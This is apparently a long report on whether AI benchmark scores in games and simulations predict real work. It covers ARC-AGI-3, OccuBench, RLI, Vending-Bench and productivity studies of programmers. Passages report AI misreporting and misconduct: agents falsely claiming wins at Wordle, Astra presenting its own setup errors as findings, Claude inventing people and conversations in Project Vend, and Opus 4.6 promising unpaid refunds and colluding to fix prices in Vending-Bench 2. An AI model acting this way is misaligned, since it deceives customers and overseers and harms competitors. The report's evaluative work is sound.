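A high puzzle score can also come from a system with no broader use. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That is more than twice the winning score of 2020, but the network can't write a report. Puzzle scores clearly don't track usefulness for specialised systems like this one, though they might among general-purpose language models, because the same advances in reasoning may help with both puzzles and useful work.

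In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to fix the problem by deliberately making the private games different from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 also has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. A developer could still train a model on thousands of new games in the same general style. ARC Prize says it wants to report scores only for systems that weren't specially prepared for the test, but it tests commercial models through an interface that doesn't reveal their training data. Astra's high score could therefore reflect faster learning, practice on similar games or both.

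### Simulated workplaces

OccuBench tries to combine the subject matter of work with the convenience of a game. Hu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, created 382 tasks in 100 scenarios, such as hospital triage, customs processing and monitoring a nuclear reactor. They argue that existing benchmarks can't cover most of these, because researchers can't test an experimental agent on, for example, a real reactor.

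A language model simulates the workplace. It receives the starting situation, the rules and a list of tools, usually about five. When the agent uses a tool, the simulator writes a plausible response, such as a list of waiting patients, and keeps track of what has changed. An automated verifier checks the whole run against a rubric. The designers can add another profession by writing a new description instead of building new software.

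One task requires the agent to deliver a medical package without letting the vehicle's battery fall below 15%. The battery starts at 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged before setting off and passed. DeepSeek V3.2 delivered the right package, but it set off without recharging and arrived with 12.5%, so it failed.

The simulator can also create the kind of surprise that interrupts routine work. Hu and colleagues instructed it to occasionally return incomplete or outdated data without warning. The average completion rate of nine models fell from 67.5% to 53.4%, but only to 62.6% when the tools failed with a clear error message instead. This supports the view that agents need more than competence at the routine version of a job. It doesn't show that a puzzle game would predict the difference, because noticing that a patient's record is incomplete also takes knowledge of what should be in it.

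OccuBench achieves this breadth by using simulated data instead of real data. The simulator makes up drug interactions instead of looking them up, so a task can test whether an agent checks for them but not whether it handles the actual values correctly. Language models also generated the tasks and then discarded those that agents always or never solved. For each remaining task, Hu and colleagues kept the version that was hardest for agents. The completion rate therefore depends partly on how they selected the tasks, and doesn't estimate the share of a nurse's or customs officer's work that an agent could do.

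The results also depend on which model simulates the workplace. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks when Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, but 29.3% when it was GPT-5.2. In a triage task, the GPT-5.2 simulator invented two empty rooms. Opus 4.6 sensibly put a patient in one of them and failed, because the rubric required the room that another patient had just left. GPT-5.2 was still the best agent under all three simulators that Hu and colleagues tried.

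Even with this poor simulator, 21 of the 28 possible pairs of agents kept the same order as under Gemini 3 Flash. OccuBench may therefore be fairly good at ranking models but unreliable at measuring how much they can do. With a third simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus, 24 of the 28 pairs kept the same order as under Gemini 3 Flash, and the average was similar, at 63.4%. That agreement is reassuring about the software, but two language models could simulate a hospital incorrectly in the same way, and someone who works in a hospital would have to check for such errors.

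## Does performance in games and simulations carry over to real work?

For most of AI's history, game-playing programs couldn't do any other work, so comparing their game scores with their usefulness made no sense. The same language model can now play a game, prepare a tax return and run a shop. Models rank in mostly the same order on games and on work, but newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which by itself would produce much of that agreement. The scores themselves are far apart. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness but reportedly passed only about a fifth of the projects in RLI.

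### Champions that could do nothing else

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used chips designed for chess to examine about 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game, after practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

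StarCraft and Dota players, like managers, have to plan with incomplete information and divide limited resources. But AlphaStar, the StarCraft agent, could only output game commands, so it couldn't have answered an email.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long argued that games were a convenient place to develop general methods for use elsewhere. Good evidence supports this. DeepMind adapted the training method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, for AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, and later used the same algorithm to make language models follow instructions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, is a more famous example but a weaker one, because it learned from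 known protein structures rather than through play.

However, methods can carry over even when game scores don't predict anything. In 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. People spent years adapting the methods to new problems, and nobody could have predicted from that score when this would lead to AlphaProof or how well the methods would work, let alone how they would affect employment.

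Researchers can give the same language model both games and real work. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) of the Bank for International Settlements tested a version of Claude that can operate a computer. They had it play Wordle, in which the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. It solved 17 of 63 puzzles, correctly reported that it had lost 4, and wrongly reported that it had won the other 42. They concluded that agents were still some way from replacing human decision-makers at central banks, where people have to notice their own mistakes.

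That is a broad conclusion to draw from a word game. When Perez-Cruz and Shin gave Claude clean pictures of the board in an ordinary chat, it solved 34 of the same puzzles, which means that many of the failures came from operating the website. But agents in the game also overrated their own work, a fault that matters in paid work because agents on RLI did the same. A game can therefore expose a kind of failure even if its score doesn't predict how often that failure will occur at work.

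### Do models that play well also do well on other tests?

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight language models' results in well-known games with their results on 20 other benchmarks. Models that did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, also tended to do well at mathematics and programming. Those that did well at Ace Attorney, a courtroom game full of dialogue, tended to do well on language tests.

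The study also used five groups of benchmark scores to predict each game's ranking. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048, a number puzzle. Even the 0.93 is weak evidence, because the formula had five weights and a constant to fit to only eight models. Chance could also explain some of the correlations between single games and single benchmarks. With eight models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation stronger than about 0.74, positive or negative, roughly one time in 20. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 comparisons, so a handful would reach that level by chance. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) also reports positive correlations, but it uses the same eight models and 20 benchmarks, so it adds little independent evidence.

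A training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* is more informative because it changed only the model's training. The paper trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris and tested it on other tasks before and after.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (arranging blocks), 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying products on a mock site) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
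| GSM8K (school mathematics), one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on the games improved performance in planning and on WebShop, a mock shop, but not in mathematics. Performance on database queries, probably the closest of the four to work that companies pay for, got worse. Some of the improvement on WebShop may come from learning to act over many turns in the prompt format that the training and the tests shared.

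Conversation games seem to predict which models people prefer better than they predict scores on tests with reference answers. *clembench-2024* (2024) has language models play games such as describing a picture so that a partner can pick it out. It compares rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across 30 models, its ranking had a tau of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so about 82% of pairs were in the same order. Across 18 models, the tau with HELM, a collection of tests with reference answers, was 0.39.

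*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) repeated the exercise with five recent models and added BrowseComp, in which an agent searches the web for facts that are hard to find. Tau was 0.60 with people's preferences in chat but 0.00 with BrowseComp, the only agent task in the comparison. Five models give only ten pairs, so the zero is weak evidence that conversation games can't predict office work. Two random rankings of five models will have a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, and the paper calls its coefficients "descriptive rather than significant".

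### How progress over time inflates a correlation

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across a sample of old and new models because newer models tend to score higher on both. This can happen even if neither benchmark would help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

If release date accounts for half of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, each benchmark correlates with release date at about 0.71. The two benchmarks will then correlate with each other at about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71), even if nothing else connects them.

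A partial correlation can correct for release date by estimating how closely two scores are related among models of the same age. If r is the correlation between the scores, and a and b are their correlations with release date, the partial correlation is (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79. If release date again accounted for half of the variation in each benchmark, the partial correlation would be (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.58. Much of the relationship would remain, but 0.79 would overstate how far a buyer could rely on it when comparing current models.

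Researchers can also compare models released within a few weeks of one another, or check whether an unusually large gain in games comes with an unusually large gain at work. All of these methods need more data than a simple correlation, and they can correct too much. If models improve over time because they reason better, and better reasoning helps with both puzzles and paid work, then removing the effect of time removes part of the connection researchers are looking for.

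A forecaster who only wants to know whether next year's agents will be more useful doesn't need the correction. But that forecaster also has no reason to prefer either work tasks or games, because almost any benchmark on which agents can still improve would support the forecast.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. The index links old tests to new ones using models evaluated on both.

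*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a score as 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply scores rise with capability. The values of C, D and s are those that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and another 170, and s is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on the easier benchmark and 2% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 170 scores 98% and 50%. The easier benchmark then has little room left to measure improvement, but the harder one can continue measuring it on the same scale.

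Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0, Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. These estimates are uncertain enough that Fable 5's interval, 158.2 to 169.2, overlaps with that of Opus 4.7, whose central estimate is 156.3. Hinchcliffe puts GPT-6 Astra at about 169 and Fable 5.2 at about 174, and their intervals also overlap. Epoch estimated Astra at 167 in September.

These five models rank in the same order on RLI as on the index, although the index includes tests as remote from freelance work as competition mathematics. But the index doesn't predict how much of the work they can do. Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-5 on the index and 2.5 percentage points higher on RLI. Fable 5.2 scored about 5 points higher than Astra on the index, but 20 percentage points higher on RLI. Some acceleration is natural, because pass rates usually rise slowly at first and faster in the middle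 of the scale. That doesn't explain why Astra, which is about 8 points above Fable 5 on the index, passed only 5 percentage points more of the projects.

The index also can't show whether games or work tasks predict better, because it gives each model a single capability score. If a model is unusually good at puzzles and mediocre at office work, that score doesn't show the difference.

### The same models on games and on work

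The table lists leading models roughly in order of release. The testing company Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA from OpenAI's GDPval and scores it with Elo ratings.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | RLI | GDPval or GDPval-AA | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 1.7% | 39% (original GDPval) | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 4.2%, older conditions | – | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – | – | 156.3 |
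| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% | 1,769 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5%, new prompt | 8.3% | 1,890 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% | 1,932 | 161.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | About 45 above Astra (version 2) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%, high effort only | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 17.9%, Anthropic's figure | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% Standard, 99.9% Provider Adapter | 20.8%, Anthropic's figure | About 45 below GPT-5.6 Sol (version 2) | About 169 |
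| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 21.3%, Anthropic's figure | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 41.3%, Anthropic's figure | – | About 174 |

The game scores come from ARC Prize, except those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which The Decoder reported. Opus 4.8's score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. ARC Prize had changed its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and it didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000 (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at high effort because there was little time for testing (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

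The RLI scores up to Fable 5 come from Scale Labs, and the later ones come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't name the evaluators. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5's GDPval-AA rating using Opus 4.8 for the 2% of tasks that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. The ratings for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from CodingFleet, a software vendor that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

Fable 5 has no official ARC-AGI-3 score. Anthropic keeps what users send to its Fable models for 30 days to monitor safety. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 under those terms because testing it would have exposed the secret games. This gap therefore affects the models that lead on freelance work. Anthropic now offers eligible business customers an arrangement without data retention, so a similar arrangement for ARC Prize might close the gap.

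Only four models in the table have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and RLI: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Astra. The two benchmarks rank five of the six pairs in the same order. The exception is Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by only 0.07 percentage points. GDPval-AA and RLI also rank GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same order.

This is weaker support for games than it seems, because release date predicts the order of the RLI scores in the table better than ARC-AGI-3 does. Every model with an RLI score did better than the one released before it, while ARC-AGI-3 gets one pair wrong. Release date does so well partly because the table lists leading models. In a wider set, newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.25% on RLI, less than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

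The same thing happens on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation in which a model controls robot arms. Anthropic reports scores of 27.6% for Fable 5.1, 29.8% for Astra, 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 64.9% for Fable 5.2. The four models rank in the same order on RLI, and they were also released in that order. Moving robot arms may draw on some of the same spatial skill as 3D design, but general progress could also explain these four results.

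### Astra at games and at work

GPT-6 Astra is the best available evidence that skill at games is separate from skill at work. It scored about 42 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, but only 2.5 times as high on RLI. Its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness is probably the fairer comparison with its RLI score, because the Center for AI Safety normally runs OpenAI's models in Codex, which uses the same memory features as that harness. If Anthropic's RLI figure also comes from Codex, then with similar memory features Astra scored almost perfectly in unfamiliar games but failed about 190 of 240 freelance projects.

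ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and argues that real tasks make the same demands. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 passed 15 and 20 freelance projects, respectively, despite scoring close to zero on the games. Some paid work evidently doesn't need the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, or needs them in a form that these models already had.

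Astra shows that those abilities aren't enough for most of the rest. When RLI launched, Scale Labs found that the most common fault in failed projects was amateurish quality, which affected 45.6% of them. An agent can understand what a client wants and still make an ugly ring. ARC Prize's games don't test craftsmanship or the use of professional software, and weren't designed to.

Astra still did better on RLI than any other model with a known game score, which fits the idea that faster learning helps with paid work. The evidence would be stronger if Astra also beat models of about the same age. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out within three weeks of it and passed 43 and 51 projects, compared with Astra's 50, and those differences are too small to mean much.

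GDPval-AA gives a more direct comparison because it includes Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's Standard ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's rating on the second version of GDPval-AA was about 45 points lower than its predecessor's. On the Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline is modest, but a forecast based on the game scores would have predicted an increase.

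Artificial Analysis also noticed that Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Opus 5. Using few actions raises an agent's score on ARC-AGI-3, but on GDPval it may mean skipping useful checks. Nobody has tested this by making Astra take more turns.

Other work tests give mixed results for Astra. It scored 69% on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer, scoring 72.6% to 65.7% in about half the time. But on *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments from the data vendor Surge AI, Astra passed 4.8% of attempts, half the rate of Fable 5.1. If work benchmarks rank the same model so differently, a game score can't predict "performance at work" in general.

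Four models provide very little evidence. Two unrelated benchmarks would rank at least five of the six pairs of models the same way about 17% of the time. Even with 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. That is too wide to show that a work benchmark predicts an outcome better than a game does if their true correlations with it are 0.7 and 0.6. Models from the same developer also aren't independent, since each usually builds on the last.

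ARC-AGI-3 may also have become too easy to be a useful predictor of real work. If ARC Prize tested Fable 5.2 in a similar harness and it scored 100%, it would tie with Astra, even though it passed 99 freelance projects on RLI and Astra passed 50. That difference is much too large to be luck.

### A vending machine in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business and then helped run a real one. This is the closest thing to a matched test of simulation and reality.

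In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep in place. The agent had to find products, order them by email, stock the machine and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from factors such as price, season and weather. The score was the agent's cash plus the value of unsold goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844.

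Some runs went far worse than the averages suggest. In one, Claude wrongly treated a delivery as having arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone might not have prevented them.

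In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic called this Project Vend and nicknamed the agent Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

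Most of the losses came from things that the simulation had left out. It had modeled customers with a formula, but real customers could talk to Claudius, and they persuaded it to hand out discount codes and sometimes to give products away. After one jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius stocked up on metal cubes and sold many of them at a loss. It also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

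Some failures did resemble those in the simulation. Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Vending-Bench was therefore useful for predicting that an agent might lose track of what was real during a long task. It was much less useful for predicting that an agent would be too eager to please its customers, and the average profit in the simulation was a poor forecast of the shop's result.

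In December 2025, Anthropic reported better results from the second phase. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the business with better tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it sold goods at a loss became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that Claudius passed on.

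Even after the shop improved, Claudius ran into laws that the simulation had not included. It was willing to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered to pay a security guard less than California's minimum wage.

*The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the agent in its newsroom in late 2025, and its journalists tried to make it fail. They convinced it to give everything away, and it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. One journalist forged a document from the company's board to overrule the agent acting as chief executive. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The test was unusually hostile, so it is weak evidence of how agents would perform in an average office, but it is still relevant because real shops have some dishonest customers.

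Andon Labs has since made a harsher version of its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost the opposite fault from Claudius. When told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it promised refunds it didn't pay and agreed with competing agents to fix prices. Both the model and the instructions differed from those in the office shop, so it isn't clear which caused the change.

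The company has also moved on to larger real businesses. In 2026, it took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of running it, including hiring the human staff. The shop is a much more demanding test than an office fridge because it owes rent and wages even if nobody buys anything.

Newer models no longer always earn more in simulations. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's figures, gives Fable 5's best final balance on Vending-Bench as $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not at the maximum setting. On RLI, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. The vending simulation would have been almost no help in choosing between them for freelance design work, though it might still be the better guide for choosing an agent to run a shop.

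## Do better scores on work tasks show up in actual work?

Programmers who use AI agents produce much more code, but the increase shrinks at each step between writing code and releasing software that people use. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where developers adopted AI early and keep a dated record of nearly every change. Scores on programming benchmarks have also risen sharply, so researchers can check how much of that progress reaches employers and customers.

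### Would anyone accept the work?

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models as agents on five kinds of task that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. But Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or asked for revisions.

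An agent can score 65% without finishing any work, because an employer usually needs all the important parts to be right. Suppose each task has ten rubric items and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. It would complete about 1% of tasks at 65% per item, 11% at 80%, and nearly half at 93%. Real rubric items aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but the example shows how a rubric score can rise for a long time before an employer notices any benefit.

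Some of the mistakes were also serious. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean one. The agents did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

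The 65% score leaves out one success, a basic chart-making task. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. The score therefore covers only work that agents still can't finish, at a single research organisation. The test grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to agents. The agents available then failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

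METR compared a benchmark's automatic grader with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into real software. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request (PR), which others review before merging it into the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

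The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, on average. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

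Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems.

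The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers not to reject patches for lacking tests. The tasks were also small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. On the other hand, OpenAI's audit found that the benchmark's tests sometimes reject correct work, which would make the real gap smaller. METR checked some failed patches for this problem and found it in only one of 27 tasks.

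### Do programmers work faster?

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time. Sixteen open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster, according to a blog post by Dubach.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been very small. At the time, the best models could complete about 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster relying only on those scores would have expected AI to save these developers a lot of time.

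That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began another in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so both results are compatible with no effect.

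METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, and eight others that take 2 hours either way. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer doesn't submit the two long tasks, the trial records 16 hours with or without AI and shows no benefit. The estimates probably understate the time AI saved, though METR can't tell by how much. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have made people less willing to work without AI.

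Time was also harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI to help. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, based partly on conversations with them. That is plausible, but the first trial showed that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

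### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

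Other things changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The company didn't assign AI at random, so heavy users may have been becoming more productive anyway. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average increases of about 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods may understate an effect that grows over time.

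The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though the target also gave them a reason to. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues couldn't measure what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

Human reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

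Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% said the increase was moderate or significant.

Code quality at the company didn't obviously collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, which is unusually favourable to them, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

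### From code to products people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Using an earlier year reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI without the researchers knowing.

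The table compares autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, with agents that write code while the developer works alongside them. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users. The figures are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
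| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work without supervision together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active quarter, so total output rose by less than the averages.

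People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who took up Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise came from busy periods, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

The number of releases can understate the increase in useful software, because a team that releases a new version every month may put twice as many features into each one. Lines of code tend to overstate it, because agents often write longer programs than necessary. The true increase probably lies somewhere between these measures, but the study can't show where.

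Demirer and colleagues also examined new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, with a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users.

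This could mean that many of the additional apps are poor, or good ones take time to find users. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

Merged pull requests and new projects on GitHub grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose above that trend from early 2025. Pull requests accelerated more than new projects, which fits the pattern among individual developers. The timing suggests that AI contributed, and by early 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of public commits.

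### What spending and revenue can show

AI companies' revenue is another possible measure of impact, since customers presumably expect to benefit from what they buy. But revenue can grow much faster than customers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

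Part of this increase came from the company's switch from another tool, Cursor, to Claude Code. The spending may have been worthwhile, because $856 is small next to a programmer's monthly salary. Still, AI's impact would have appeared to grow far faster if measured by the AI developer's revenue from this company than if measured by the number of finished changes.

Revenue and benchmark scores have both risen over time, so a close fit between them is weak evidence that one predicts the other, as it is for two benchmarks. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year and an AI company's revenue doubles each year. Revenue plotted on a logarithmic scale against the index forms a straight line, as if each 15-point gain doubled it. But the number of electric cars in the world would fit the index just as well if it grew by a steady 25% a year.

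A better test is whether revenue growth speeds up after growth in the index does, or whether the companies whose models improve most also gain the most customers. Even then, a price cut or a new sales contract could raise revenue at the same time as a model release.

He and his colleagues ran into the problem of a shared upward trend when they tried to estimate how much each new Claude model had raised developers' output. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, a month without a launch, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. AI use was rising so steeply across the company that almost any date would have looked like the start of an improvement.

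### Why the gains shrink

One explanation is that benchmarks leave out company context. Without it, agents would be less useful on old programs, because often only employees know their history. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so context may not fully explain the difference.

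Bottlenecks elsewhere in a job also reduce the gain. If an agent writes code ten times as fast but one person still has to approve each release, most of the new code will wait. Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain of such stages. In a simplified version of their model, if a stage receives x times as much work from the stage before it and people's effort stays the same, its output is multiplied by:

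(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

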